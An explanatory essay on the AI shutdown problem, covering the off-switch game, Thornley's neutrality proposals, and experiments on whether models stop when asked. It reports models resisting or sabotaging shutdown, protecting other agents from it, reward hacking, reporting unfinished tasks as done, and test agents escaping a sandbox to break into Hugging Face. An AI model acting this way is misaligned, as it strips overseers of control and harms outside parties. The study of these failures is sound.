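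Suppose the machine estimates an 80% chance that its action is worth +10 to the person and a 20% chance that it is worth −20.

| Choice | If the action is good (80%) | If the action is bad (20%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −20 | 4 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask a person who never errs | +10 | 0 | 8 |

Asking first is worth twice as much to the machine as acting, because the person stops the action only when it would do harm. Leaving the off switch alone therefore serves the machine's own goal, and it needs no separate reward for doing so.

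Real people make mistakes. If the person misjudges good and bad actions at the same rate *e*, the machine loses an average of 8*e* points when good actions are stopped and 4*e* when bad ones are allowed. Asking then yields an average of 8 − 12*e* points. At an error rate of one third, this equals the 4 points from acting at once, and above that rate the machine does better by not asking.

The machine's confidence also matters. If it thinks the action has a 99% chance of being good, acting is worth 9.7 and asking is worth 9.9 − 10.1*e*, so it stops asking once the person's error rate, *e*, exceeds about 2%. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also notes that a robot has less incentive to let people switch it off if it is too certain of what they want and knows that they are irrational.

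This makes the switch least reliable when the machine is confident but wrong, which is when people need it most. A machine that is certain its action is good expects to gain nothing by asking, even if it is mistaken. Suppose the machine is 99% confident, the true chance of a good action is only 30%, and the person errs 5% of the time. The machine would calculate that it should act without asking, but acting is actually worth −11 on average, while asking is worth about 2.

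A machine's uncertainty may also fail to cover the part of its goal that is wrong. Soares and colleagues imagine a machine built to maximise people's inner satisfaction, with the details left for it to learn. It might study whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would still resist anyone who tried to switch it off to stop the drugging, because it is unsure only about which drug to use and not about whether satisfaction is the right goal. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) raises the further risk that machines that learn from correction gain by manipulating people into corrections that let them score higher.

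Even when a person is rational and a machine shares the person's goal, they may do better if the machine doesn't always ask permission, because the person may not see everything relevant to the decision. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) gives the example of someone who wants to delete some files. She can see only which version of the operating system she has, and the machine has access only to which version its code was written for. Code for the newer version would crash the older one. If the machine always asks, a person with the older system has to refuse every time, since the code might be for the newer one. More of the files get deleted if the machine runs code for the older version without asking, provided that code does no serious harm on the newer system.

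### Why useful agents care about the button

In *The shutdown problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley proves three theorems about which preferences lead an agent to interfere with its shutdown button. The theorems cover a wider class of agents than expected-utility maximisers.

In the first theorem, an agent can leave the button alone (with, say, a 50% chance of a press), try to prevent a press (10%) or try to cause one (90%). An agent that prefers the outcome without a press will reliably try to prevent one, and an agent that prefers the outcome with a press will try to cause one. Most of the theorem's conditions are mild, such as that the agent thinks one step ahead and prefers better odds of a better result. The theorem also assumes that the agent cares only about results and doesn't object to meddling with the button in itself.

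This theorem would not apply to an agent with no preference about the button, but the second theorem shows how hard it is for a useful agent to have no such preference. Thornley imagines an agent that discovers between 0 and 5 facts in either a short run or a long one, and prefers more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. Suppose it is indifferent between 5 facts in a short run and 3 in a long one. It prefers 4 facts in a long run to 3, so it must also prefer them to 5 in a short run. The agent can therefore be indifferent between each short run and at most one long run. That allows indifference in at most 6 of the 36 possible pairs, and in the other 30 or more the agent has a preference about when it shuts down.

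The third theorem concerns patience, the willingness to give up some score now for more later, which an agent needs for any job whose benefits come later. In some cases, a patient agent will also give up some score now to influence whether the button is pressed later, and more patient agents will give up more.

Thornley proposes dropping an assumption called *completeness*, which requires an agent with no preference between two options to regard them as exactly equal. People often violate it. Someone who can't choose between a week in the mountains and a week by the sea may still be unable to choose when the mountain hotel adds free breakfast. If they had regarded the two holidays as exactly equal, the breakfast would have led them to choose the mountains. An agent that similarly lacked a preference between short and long runs could prefer more facts to fewer without having a preference about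 how long it ran.

### No preference between short and long runs

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, such an agent is *neutral*, meaning roughly that it never gives anything up to make a shorter or longer run more likely. Cullen and colleagues compare such an agent to a person who is certain that nothing he does can change his chance of dying at any moment.

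Utility indifference makes an agent plan as if its shutdown button had no chance of being pressed. A neutral agent treats the chance as fixed, whatever it is, so it can still prepare for a press, such as by doing the most urgent work first. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines ideas from Thornley and the off-switch game. It describes a machine that serves human preferences and whose preferences about outcomes must not depend on its preferences about shutdown.

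To train neutral agents, researchers reward them less for repeatedly choosing the same length. In the experiments, an agent collects coins in a small grid, where stepping on a certain square delays shutdown. It repeats the same grid many times, and on the *i*th run a coin of value *c* earns

reward = λ^(*a* − (*i* − 1)/*k*) × *c*/*m*

Here *k* is the number of possible run lengths, *a* is how many times the agent has already chosen the current length, and *m* is the most it could collect in a run of that length. The number λ is below 1, and Cullen and colleagues set it at 0.9. Suppose there are two possible lengths and the agent has chosen the long run twice. If it collects the maximum on its third run, it earns 0.9 if that run is long and about 1.11 if it is short. Since the agent can't remember its earlier choices, it can't alternate. Its best policy is to pick a length at random and collect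 as much as that length allows.

*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2025) first tested this on very simple agents. Cullen and colleagues then trained neural networks and tested them on grids they hadn't seen. Agents trained by the two methods scored 0.75 and 0.77 on a neutrality scale where 1 means an even choice between two lengths. They also collected 11% and 18% more of the coins available for the length they chose than agents with ordinary rewards did. The ordinary agents had done better on the training grids, so the researchers suspect that choosing at random kept the neutral agents from memorising those grids.

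The June 2026 version of *Towards shutdownable agents* also describes training two small language models on written choices between short and long runs. It then tests whether the models would give something up to influence shutdown, which the training questions hadn't covered. In an example with invented numbers, a short run scores 10, a long run scores 100, and both are equally likely. By giving up 5 points, the model can raise the chance of the long run to 90%. This raises the average score from 55 to 86, so a maximiser does it. A neutral agent refuses, because it would end up with 5 points fewer whichever length it got.

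| Model | Average probability of paying, before training | After training | Questions where paying was the likeliest answer, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 62% | 30% | 59% | 0.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | 23% | 53% | 0% |

The training clearly generalised, but a neutral agent would never accept a lower score to influence its shutdown, and these models still gave substantial probability to doing so. Llama also learned a cruder rule than the team intended, becoming reluctant to influence shutdown even when doing so would have improved its score for every length of run. In an earlier experiment, training cut the rate at which a smaller Llama model chose to influence a human overseer from 91% to 47%. All of these models picked from a short list with the trade-offs written out, which is far simpler than a long job in which the agent has to work out for itself what affects its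 shutdown.

In a reply under *Towards shutdownable agents*, Thornley concedes that a neutral agent might build other machines if doing so looked worthwhile no matter how long it ran. He argues that exact copies would also be neutral, and that training a different kind of machine would leave the agent with its own alignment problem, much as Gans argued about the paperclip maximiser's helpers. A neutral agent also wouldn't give anything up to hide what it was building from its human supervisors, so Thornley expects them to notice.

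### What neutrality costs and whether agents need it

Thorstad (2026) objects in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that neutral agents give up too much. Suppose a short run offers one coin and a long run offers 100. An ordinary agent takes the long run and collects 100, while a neutral one chooses at random and averages 50.5. Cullen and colleagues' usefulness score doesn't show this loss, because it compares each run only with the best run of the same length. They acknowledge that the expected number of coins would be closer to what people mean by usefulness, but they don't use it because an agent that did well on it would have to prefer longer runs and might therefore resist shutdown.

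How much this matters depends on the job. A delivery robot that treats a flat battery like any other shutdown has no reason to detour to recharge, but for a broom that should have stopped an hour ago, indifference to running longer is an advantage. Neutrality applies only to when the agent shuts down and doesn't limit how hard it works until then. A neutral broom that maximises would still flood the workshop if nobody pressed the button.

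Thorstad also doubts that the theorems show a need for such measures. Thornley's first theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to stop. Thorstad gives the example of his dog, which prefers to eat things it finds on walks but drops them when he asks. A request can change an agent's behaviour in two ways. It gives the agent evidence that carrying on would do harm. Also, an agent that cares about people's wishes will see a difference between meddling with a button when nobody has asked it to stop and doing so after being told to stop.

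In the off-switch game, a machine accepts being stopped because it treats the request as evidence of what people want, so a machine that is wrongly sure of what they want will discount the request. A machine might also stop because it has been trained to care about people's wishes. Thornley had argued that nobody could be confident of having trained an aversion to interfering with shutdown that was general and strong enough. Thorstad replies that agents need that specific aversion only if they would otherwise ignore people's requests. He is mainly concerned with catastrophes, where an agent would have to disregard an emphatic warning. An agent that cares somewhat about people's wishes might heed that warning but still finish a small job after being told to stop, as some language models have done in tests.

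Thorstad makes a similar reply to a 2023 theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar. They assume that training fixes an agent's behaviour only in the situations it has met, and that every reward function consistent with that training is equally likely. In a new situation with one way to shut down and many ways to carry on, most of those functions favour carrying on. He answers that a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is also unlikely to steal an albino garden snake, though it has never seen one. An agent could likewise apply what it has learned about requests to a new request. He accepts that current training may include too few examples of shutdown requests and that adding more could make agents safer.

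## Experiments on whether AI systems stop when they should

Thorstad's reply assumes that a model which has learned to follow people's requests will also stop when asked. Researchers can test this by asking a model to stop partway through a job. They can also see whether it stops on its own once the job is done, as the apprentice expected his broom to do.

### Points for not finishing

In a 2016 experiment by Amodei and colleagues, the *CoastRunners* agent circled instead of finishing its race. They used the game's score as its reward, assuming that a high score would mean a finished race. But hitting targets along the course also earns points, and the agent found a lagoon where it could hit three of them each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, yet on average it scored 20% more than human players.

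Human players know the race ends at the finish line. The agent's score had no such limit, so finishing mattered only if it earned more points than circling. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) retell the race in *AI Finds A Way*, along with 25 other anecdotes from AI research. They think the agent probably wouldn't have learned to circle if the course had no lagoon or if the targets had been elsewhere. Nobody could have found the fault by reading the scoring rules alone.

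Two of their other examples follow the same pattern. In battles from the game *StarCraft II*, agents earned reward for damaging enemy units and their shields. Some enemies' shields grow back, so the agents let them recover and then damaged them again instead of winning the battle. After the designers closed this loophole, the agents found a way to break the simulator. In a 2021 contest based on the dungeon game *NetHack*, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels killing monsters, although the aim is to fetch an amulet from the bottom and return to the surface.

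Dharna and colleagues chose these cases because the behaviour had surprised the people involved, so the collection can't show how common it is. The game-playing agents had also learned from little except a score, whereas a language model is trained on a great deal of text about races and can explain what it means to finish one. Researchers therefore have to test separately whether language models keep working on their own tasks after they should stop.

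### Noticing that the job is done

*Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) separately scored two failures that most tests would count as the same. A robot told to turn on a lamp might never find it, or it might turn it on, not notice that the task is complete, and wander round the house looking for something else to do. The study gave 20 models control of a simulated household robot for 1,000 short tasks. At each step, the model saw one picture from the robot's point of view and wasn't told whether its last action had worked. To succeed, it had to achieve the right result and then end the task with a correct report.

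Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B did the physical work about equally well, achieving the right result in 40.4% and 39.9% of tasks. But Doubao-Seed also reported correctly in 37.1% of all tasks, compared with only 17.4% for InternVL. InternVL therefore failed to correctly report more than half of the tasks it had completed, typically because it used up its steps without reporting. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the gap between the two rates was only 1.3 percentage points.

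GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4 tended to make the opposite mistake, reporting results they hadn't achieved. A developer who trains a model to finish sooner could therefore make it stop before the work is done. Chen and colleagues also tried telling the models whether each action had succeeded. This generally improved the physical work, but it improved the reports only for models whose reports already matched what they had done.

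*Are We There Yet?* (2026) found similar trouble in agents that operate desktop software for blind users. The agents failed to stop properly in 410 of 2,148 partly completed attempts (19.1%), either stopping too early or carrying on too long. In one case, an agent added the new spreadsheet page the user had asked for, then kept adding more pages instead of declaring the job done.

These lapses matter because the model itself often determines when the work stops. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) surveyed the software frameworks that developers use to run agents. In many of them, the work ends when the model writes a particular marker, stops asking to use tools or calls a special "finished" function. A limit on the number of steps serves as a backstop, but an agent that reaches it may or may not have completed the job. Agents can also keep reasoning or using tools after giving a final answer,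 which *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) calls a "termination miss".

Some tasks can't be finished. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) found that agents frequently keep working when they lack a tool the task requires. A better test of whether the task is complete wouldn't help these agents stop, because they can't complete it.

### Keeping two levels steady

A thermostat never finishes its job, but it has to stop heating whenever the room is warm enough. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, tested whether language models could do work of this kind, in which too much is as bad as too little. They used two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, and four simulations made only of text and numbers:

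- **Harvesting:** A stock of food grows back after each harvest, and the model chooses how much to take.
- **One target:** The model has to keep a level near its target. It can add to the level but not subtract from it, while random changes push the level up or down.
- **Two targets:** The model has to do the same for two independent levels at once.
- **Two growing totals:** The model divides up to ten units per step between two totals. Each extra unit earns less as a total grows, and there is a penalty for letting the totals drift apart.

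Each model did ten runs of 100 steps in each simulation. At every step, it received the full history of the run and a separate figure for each kind of reward.

With one target, both models mostly kept the level near it, and the rare failures didn't escalate. With two targets, some runs went well for dozens of steps before the model began pushing one level far past its limit. The most extreme case came from GPT-4o mini. Both levels had a target of 100, and the model earned one point for each unit it added. Once a level was more than ten above or below its target, the model lost ten points for every unit of the difference.

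| Step | Units added to the second level | Distance above target | Approximate penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 31 | 15 | 309 | 3,090 |
| 47 | 85 | 1,038 | 10,380 |
| 99 | 325 | 10,984 | 109,840 |

At step 99, the model gained 325 and lost about 110,000 points, with the gain coming from adding units. It could have let the level fall by adding nothing, because the random changes lowered it on average. Meanwhile, the model kept the first level within a few units of its target.

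Unlike the boat in *CoastRunners*, which collected as many points as it could, this model was losing points. Models also lost points in the test with two growing totals. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku at first divided its ten units fairly evenly, but from step 11 it put all ten into the first total. The totals ended at 1,076 and 154. By the simulation's formulas, the last ten units earned about 0.9 points and would have earned about 6.3 in the second total, while the penalty for imbalance on that step was 460. When Pihlakas and Kuriakose added a hint that the totals needed balancing, the models did better, but GPT-4o mini still finished one run with totals of 125 and 1,105.

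In the harvesting simulation, Claude 3.5 Haiku took too much for the stock to recover well, while GPT-4o mini often took too little. Near the end of one run, when the stock was at its maximum of 20, GPT-4o mini was repeatedly taking 2, then 3, then 4. It could have taken 5 at every step, since the stock would have grown back to 20 each time.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest four possible causes, which may overlap. The models may copy the pattern of their own recent answers. They may default to treating more reward as always better. Their training may have added different rewards together, so that plenty of one makes up for a lack of another. Or a long, repetitive conversation may shift a model's internal state in a way that resembles boredom or fatigue.

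The copying explanation fits the published runs particularly well. In the run that reached almost 11,000, the model's additions to the second level grew by five each time, with a few interruptions. In another run, GPT-4o mini had pushed a level more than 200 above its target when its additions began to shrink by one each step, from 10 to 3. A system trying to make the level as high as possible would have no reason to shrink its additions. But copying doesn't explain how a sequence starts, and an agent that overshoots its target out of habit does as much damage as one that does so deliberately.

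The experiments show that a model can handle one limit and then fail with two, even when every figure it needs is on the screen. They don't show how often any of the failures happen. Pihlakas and Kuriakose found the failures by reading and labelling the logs by hand, and they report no overall rates, although they have published the data. Both models were small and are now old, and the February 2026 version of the paper adds no newer ones.

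### Who declares the work finished

Revising a document is harder to end than keeping a level steady, because there is usually something left to change. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov, 2026), six language models revised their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before a conversation. Each model started with an empty prompt. In each round, it drafted a new version, tested it in conversations, and then either adopted it or declared that no further change was needed. The limit was normally 20 rounds.

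Each model did three runs under each of three sets of instructions, for 54 runs in all. One set gave the models no goal, one told them to make themselves happier, and one told them to make themselves better in whatever sense they chose.

| Model | Runs it declared finished, out of 9 | Average number of versions | Drafts it rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 | 2.8 | 71.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 | 3.0 | 68.2% |
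| Grok-4 | 6 | 12.6 | 18.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 | 13.7 | 15.8% |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 | 17.7 | 43.8% |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 18.0 | 3.6% |

Stroganov let one of GPT-4o's runs continue to 101 versions to see whether it would stop later, and it didn't. The prompt stayed at about 200 to 300 words while its wording kept changing. Version 50 had the same eight sections as version 49, with "Enhanced" replaced by "Unbounded" and "Adaptive" by "Dynamic", but GPT-4o called the change a "remarkable evolution" in its note.

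GPT-4o rarely rejected its own drafts, so nearly every draft counted as progress, which may help explain why it had trouble finishing. But rejecting drafts is only loosely linked to stopping. Gemini-3 Pro rejected far more drafts than Grok-4 yet declared itself finished less often.

Stroganov concludes that stopping depended more on the model than on its instructions, though the instructions still made a considerable difference. Models declared themselves finished in 15 of 18 runs when they had no goal and were explicitly allowed to stop at once, but in only 7 of 18 when they had to improve. Three of the unfinished runs were Grok-4's, and they ended after 18 or 19 versions because the model reached a technical limit on how much text it could take in.

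A model that stopped after one version did not necessarily stop at the right point either. "Better" had no fixed meaning in these runs, so the model might have missed a useful change. The comparison shows that capable models given the same open-ended task can stop at very different points.

### A shutdown notice between maths problems

People need to be able to stop a system that can't be counted on to stop by itself. In 2025, Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research gave 13 models a series of maths problems. Partway through, each model received a notice that asking for the next problem would shut down the computer it was working on. The researchers counted how often a model interfered with the shutdown to continue working.

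According to ScienceAlert, 8 of the 13 models interfered at least once in 1,000 trials when their instructions didn't mention shutdown. Thorstad reports rates between 88% and 95% for the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4 and Grok 3 always allowed the shutdown unless the researchers told them to avoid it.

Fewer models interfered when they were instructed to allow shutdown, but six still did. Thorstad reports that the instruction cut the rate of interference to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, though ScienceAlert lists GPT-5 among the models that still resisted. Both could be right if GPT-5 interfered too rarely to change the rounded figure, or only when the instruction was in a different place. Grok 4's rate depended heavily on the instruction's wording and position.

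| What Grok 4's instructions told it | Runs in which it interfered |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown | 92.6% |
| To allow shutdown | 72% |
| To allow shutdown, with the instruction in the system prompt | 97% |
| To allow shutdown even if it interrupted the task | 67% |
| That shutdown took priority over every other instruction | 2% |

The 97% is surprising because a system prompt should carry more authority than a user's message. Most of the tested models resisted more when the instruction was in the system prompt. A developer who put a sensible rule there, where it seems safest, could therefore have increased resistance.

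### Unfinished work, unclear orders or survival

Petr Lebedev, a spokesman for Palisade, gave ScienceAlert an example much like Russell's milk-fetching robot. In Lebedev's example, a robot looks both ways before crossing the road so that it can deliver a cup of coffee. On this view, the models interfered because they still had maths problems to solve, and some of them gave that reason when asked.

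Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies what goes on inside AI models, thought that unclear instructions were to blame. Its paper *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers had told the model to solve all the problems, but the notice then made that impossible. They counted any response other than immediately asking for the next problem as a failure to comply, even if the model only tried to save its answers first.

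| Condition | Gemini 2.5 Pro complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance warning of a shutdown | 7% |
| Advance warning, with an instruction to comply | 84% |
| Instruction that shutdown takes priority over the task | 100% |
| The same priority, plus notice that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Shutdown only after the task is finished | 100% |

Each figure comes from about 1,000 runs. The team then ran o3 and o4-mini 500 times each with the clearer instructions, and neither tried to avoid shutdown. With no failures in those 1,000 runs, the true rate is probably below about 0.3%, which is low but could still matter for a product people use millions of times a day.

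The last two rows of the table are evidence against a drive to survive. A model that valued its own existence should have resisted more when told it would be wiped and replaced, and finishing the maths should have made no difference. But the models may not have believed the threat. In 89% of the runs where Gemini failed to comply despite the advance warning, its written reasoning included the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle.

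Peter J. Marshall, a professor of psychology and neuroscience, also distinguishes staying switched on from staying alive. As Digi24 summarises his argument, a rabbit's body continually rebuilds itself, while an AI system depends on equipment that people maintain. Resisting shutdown only allowed the models to continue their task.

Unclear instructions don't explain all of the interference either. Grok 4 still interfered in 67% of runs after Palisade told it to allow shutdown even if that interrupted the task, an instruction that seems clear. Google DeepMind didn't test Grok 4. In its own experiment, Palisade's wording worked less well than DeepMind's version, which also told the model to comply by continuing to ask for the next problem. Some apparent resistance may therefore have come from models that didn't know how to comply.

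A commenter on the DeepMind post objected that the researchers had explained away the behavior worth studying, in which a model avoids shutdown as an instrumental goal, because staying on helps it finish its task. The commenter argued that if a firm instruction prevents this, the model may be giving more weight to the instruction than to the argument for staying on, and people can't write such an instruction for every harmful step that might help with a task. Another commenter replied that the model was reasoning narrowly about one task, and that the experiment gave no evidence that it generally tries to stay on regardless of the task.

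The two explanations are more compatible than the dispute suggests. An unfinished task gives the model a reason to continue, and if the order of priority among its instructions is unclear, it can act on that reason instead of stopping. Under either explanation, the model, like Soares's broom, needs no wish to live in order to keep going.

Thorstad accepts that some models resist shutdown in some situations, but he doubts that we can learn much about catastrophes from the Palisade results, because the models had no reason to think that solving another maths problem would hurt anyone. He also attributes most of the remaining problem to Grok 4. That is fair for the runs in which shutdown had clear priority, but less reassuring for users who forget to state that shutdown takes priority.

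A test for a broader tendency must not push the model towards resistance. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) tries to avoid this by placing agents among ordinary files, policies, logs and running services, then checking whether they protect themselves or gather resources without a strong prompt to do so.

### Stopping in the middle of ordinary work

Maths problems with a shutdown notice are an unusual task, and a model may recognise the set-up as a test. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) used recordings of coding work instead. They cut each recording off partway through, added a request to stop and recorded how a model responded. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified (software repairs), Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line jobs) and SWE-chat (real conversations between developers and coding agents). Seven models, six wordings of the request and ten stopping points in each of 150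 tasks or conversations gave 63,000 tests.

When asked to stop, the models could comply, postpone, refuse or first check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from an authorised operator. They failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. In a smaller set of tests, the models had no way to check who had sent the request. In a third set, the researchers hid a false order to stop in a file or query result that the model read during its work, so stopping was a mistake.

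| Model | Kept going on Terminal-Bench, signature check available | Kept going on Terminal-Bench, no check | Kept going on SWE-chat, check available | Obeyed a false order, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 6.1% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 1.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 1.8% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 0% | 15 |
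| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 0% | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0% | 23.0% | 0% | 1 |

Qwen ignored every false order but also kept going after nearly half of the genuine ones it couldn't check. Gemini obeyed most of the genuine orders and most of the false ones. An agent that obeys any order to stop is easy for a stranger to sabotage, a danger the designers of Dick's wartime factories also had to consider. Fable 5 obeyed only one false order, but it kept going after 23% of the genuine ones. That figure fell to 0% when it could check the signature. Without that check, it is hard to tell whether a model that keeps going is stubborn or sensibly cautious.

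In 60.8% of the failures on SWE-chat, the model had already checked the request's signature and learned that the request was genuine. In one test, Kimi confirmed a scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because its repair was "complete and unsubmitted". Kimi also received a request saying that it had used 95% of its token budget and should stop immediately. It treated this as a deadline, writing, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

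Explaining an order to stop can evidently give a model a reason to hurry. In all three sets of tasks, models had the fewest failures when told that the requesting team had cancelled the job and wouldn't use the changes. That left no reason to finish, which fits the view that unfinished work causes much of the resistance. But the reasons that models gave varied with the setting. On Terminal-Bench, models complained in 38.6% of the failures that the request looked suspicious. Most of those complaints came from Qwen, which seldom used the check that would have resolved them.

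The failure rate also varied with the stage of the work, but not in a consistent way. On SWE-bench, it rose from 0.3% in the first tenth of the recording to 1.2% in the last. A finished repair may be worth nothing to its user until it is submitted, so a model graded pass or fail has the most to lose just before the end. On Terminal-Bench, however, the rate was highest around the middle and lowest at the end, and on SWE-chat it hardly changed.

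The scoring probably exaggerates some of the resistance. In 18.5% of the failures on SWE-chat, the model agreed to stop and mentioned no unfinished work but chose the option to postpone, which looks more like a mistaken selection than an attempt to keep working. The scoring could also miss a more serious problem, an agent that talks its operator out of sending the request to stop. The models had no chance to influence whether the request was sent, and such an agent would count as fully compliant. The benchmark tests also did not carry out the models' commands, so they measured what the models proposed to do next.

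Biyani and colleagues had two other AI models rate how likely each transcript was to come from a test, with 1 meaning certainly a test. Transcripts based on real developer conversations from SWE-chat averaged 0.79, close to the 0.81 for transcripts of genuine use. Those based on the two benchmarks scored about 0.95 or higher. The SWE-chat results are therefore less likely than the benchmark results to reflect models behaving well because they detected a test, assuming the tested models respond to roughly the same cues as the judges.

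Grok 4 interfered with shutdown in most of Palisade's runs, while Grok 4.6 almost always complied in the coding tests, but this doesn't establish that newer models are safer, because the tests differed. Palisade's models had to trigger their own shutdown by asking for another problem. In the coding tests, somebody told the model to stop, and stopping was one of the answers it could choose.

### Shutting down another agent

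Companies increasingly run several agents together, and one agent may be able to affect another's shutdown. Amelie Knecht, Ulysse Schaller and colleagues tested 17 models in such groups in September 2026. Financial Express reported that agents sabotaged another agent's shutdown in 38.3% of the runs with several agents, compared with 8.4% in control experiments. Agents sabotaged shutdowns more often when the shutdown was harder to reverse and when the group was larger. Telling them not to interfere reduced the sabotage but didn't eliminate it.

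The presence of another agent can also change how a model responds to its own shutdown. *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* tested GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3 on decisions about shutdown, with and without another AI in the scenario. GPT-4o acted to preserve itself in 1% of cases without another AI and 43% with one, while Gemini 3 Flash's rate rose from 2% to 83%. At least one of the four models complied fully throughout.

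An agent's unfinished task doesn't obviously explain why it would protect a colleague. It could if the two shared a job, since losing one might leave the other unable to finish. An irreversible shutdown would then set the group back more than a temporary one, which would fit the pattern Knecht and colleagues found. The models might also have learned from human writing to stand by a colleague. An experiment could separate these explanations by giving the second agent work unrelated to the first agent's task, or no work at all.

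Whether an AI system would protect another from being shut down matters for any plan to have one system watch over another and switch it off when it goes too far, because a supervisor that did so would be of little use.

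## Deployed systems that ran on, and rules for stopping them

Human supervisors can fail too, even when a machine doesn't resist being stopped. On 1 August 2012, the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because a trading program kept buying and selling shares after filling customers' orders. The program, which wasn't an AI agent, traded for about 45 minutes while Knight's staff tried to work out what was wrong.

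### A trading program that lost count

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, reconstructed the failure in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight's automated router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges. An old feature of the router, called Power Peg, counted the shares traded and stopped sending orders once the customer's order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005, it moved the counter to another part of the router and didn't retest Power Peg, which could still send orders but would no longer stop when the customer's order was filled.

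In late July 2012, Knight installed new code meant to replace Power Peg. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the last one, and nobody checked. On 1 August, the seven updated servers handled their orders correctly, but the setting started Power Peg on the eighth server.

The faulty code turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the orders were complete but didn't send that information to the router. By the time the trading stopped, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and sold short about $3.15 billion of others.

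This is a very clear case of a system that failed to register that its task was finished. Each order was for an exact number of shares, so the system needed a working counter rather than a better goal or a more cautious way of choosing plans.

Knight also struggled to stop the program from outside. Starting at 8:01 that morning, an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alarms, and staff generally didn't read them. When trading began, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but nothing connected that limit to the router. Technicians then removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which started Power Peg on those as well.

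Unlike the owner of Wiener's bottle factory, Knight's staff knew they had a problem, but they looked for the cause before disconnecting the system from the market. Each minute of the search added about $10 million to the loss on average. The SEC found that the staff had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. An automatic cap on the firm's total position would have worked even if nobody had found the cause.

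A federal rule had required such a cap since 2011. Brokers had to block orders that exceeded preset limits, and Knight's own review had concluded that the firm complied. Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC's first case under the rule, without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013).

### From a missing file to a break-in

The AI agents that broke into the company Hugging Face in July 2026 also had tasks with a definite end, but the harm came from how they pursued those tasks. OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, a set of exercises that measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. According to OpenAI's technical report, the tests ran in a sandbox, a closed environment that should have had no route to the open internet. OpenAI had disabled some safeguards to measure everything the models could do. A research prototype that OpenAI didn't intend to release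 carried out much of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

The trouble began two months earlier, on 8 May, when an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet using online files that it couldn't reach. OpenAI hadn't meant the task to be impossible. After working on it for a long time, the agent tried and failed to break through to the internet. Four days later, another agent that lacked a file left a note in a shared store of software, asking any agent that had the file to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the store became a message board.

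OpenAI had several chances to intervene. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm about the ExploitGym tests. The staff on call traced the activity to the agents but advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. On 4 July, the agents' heavy use of the store put it out of service, and OpenAI took it offline the next day. OpenAI blocked the weaknesses it had found and resumed the tests on 7 July. By 8 July, agents had found another way out. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed or failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

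Over the following days, agents used login credentials that other people had left exposed online to get into Hugging Face's systems. They ran code in 41 of the server processes behind its datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI did not notice suspicious activity until 19 July, six days after the attack ended. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI discovered its own role when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

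### What the agents were trying to do

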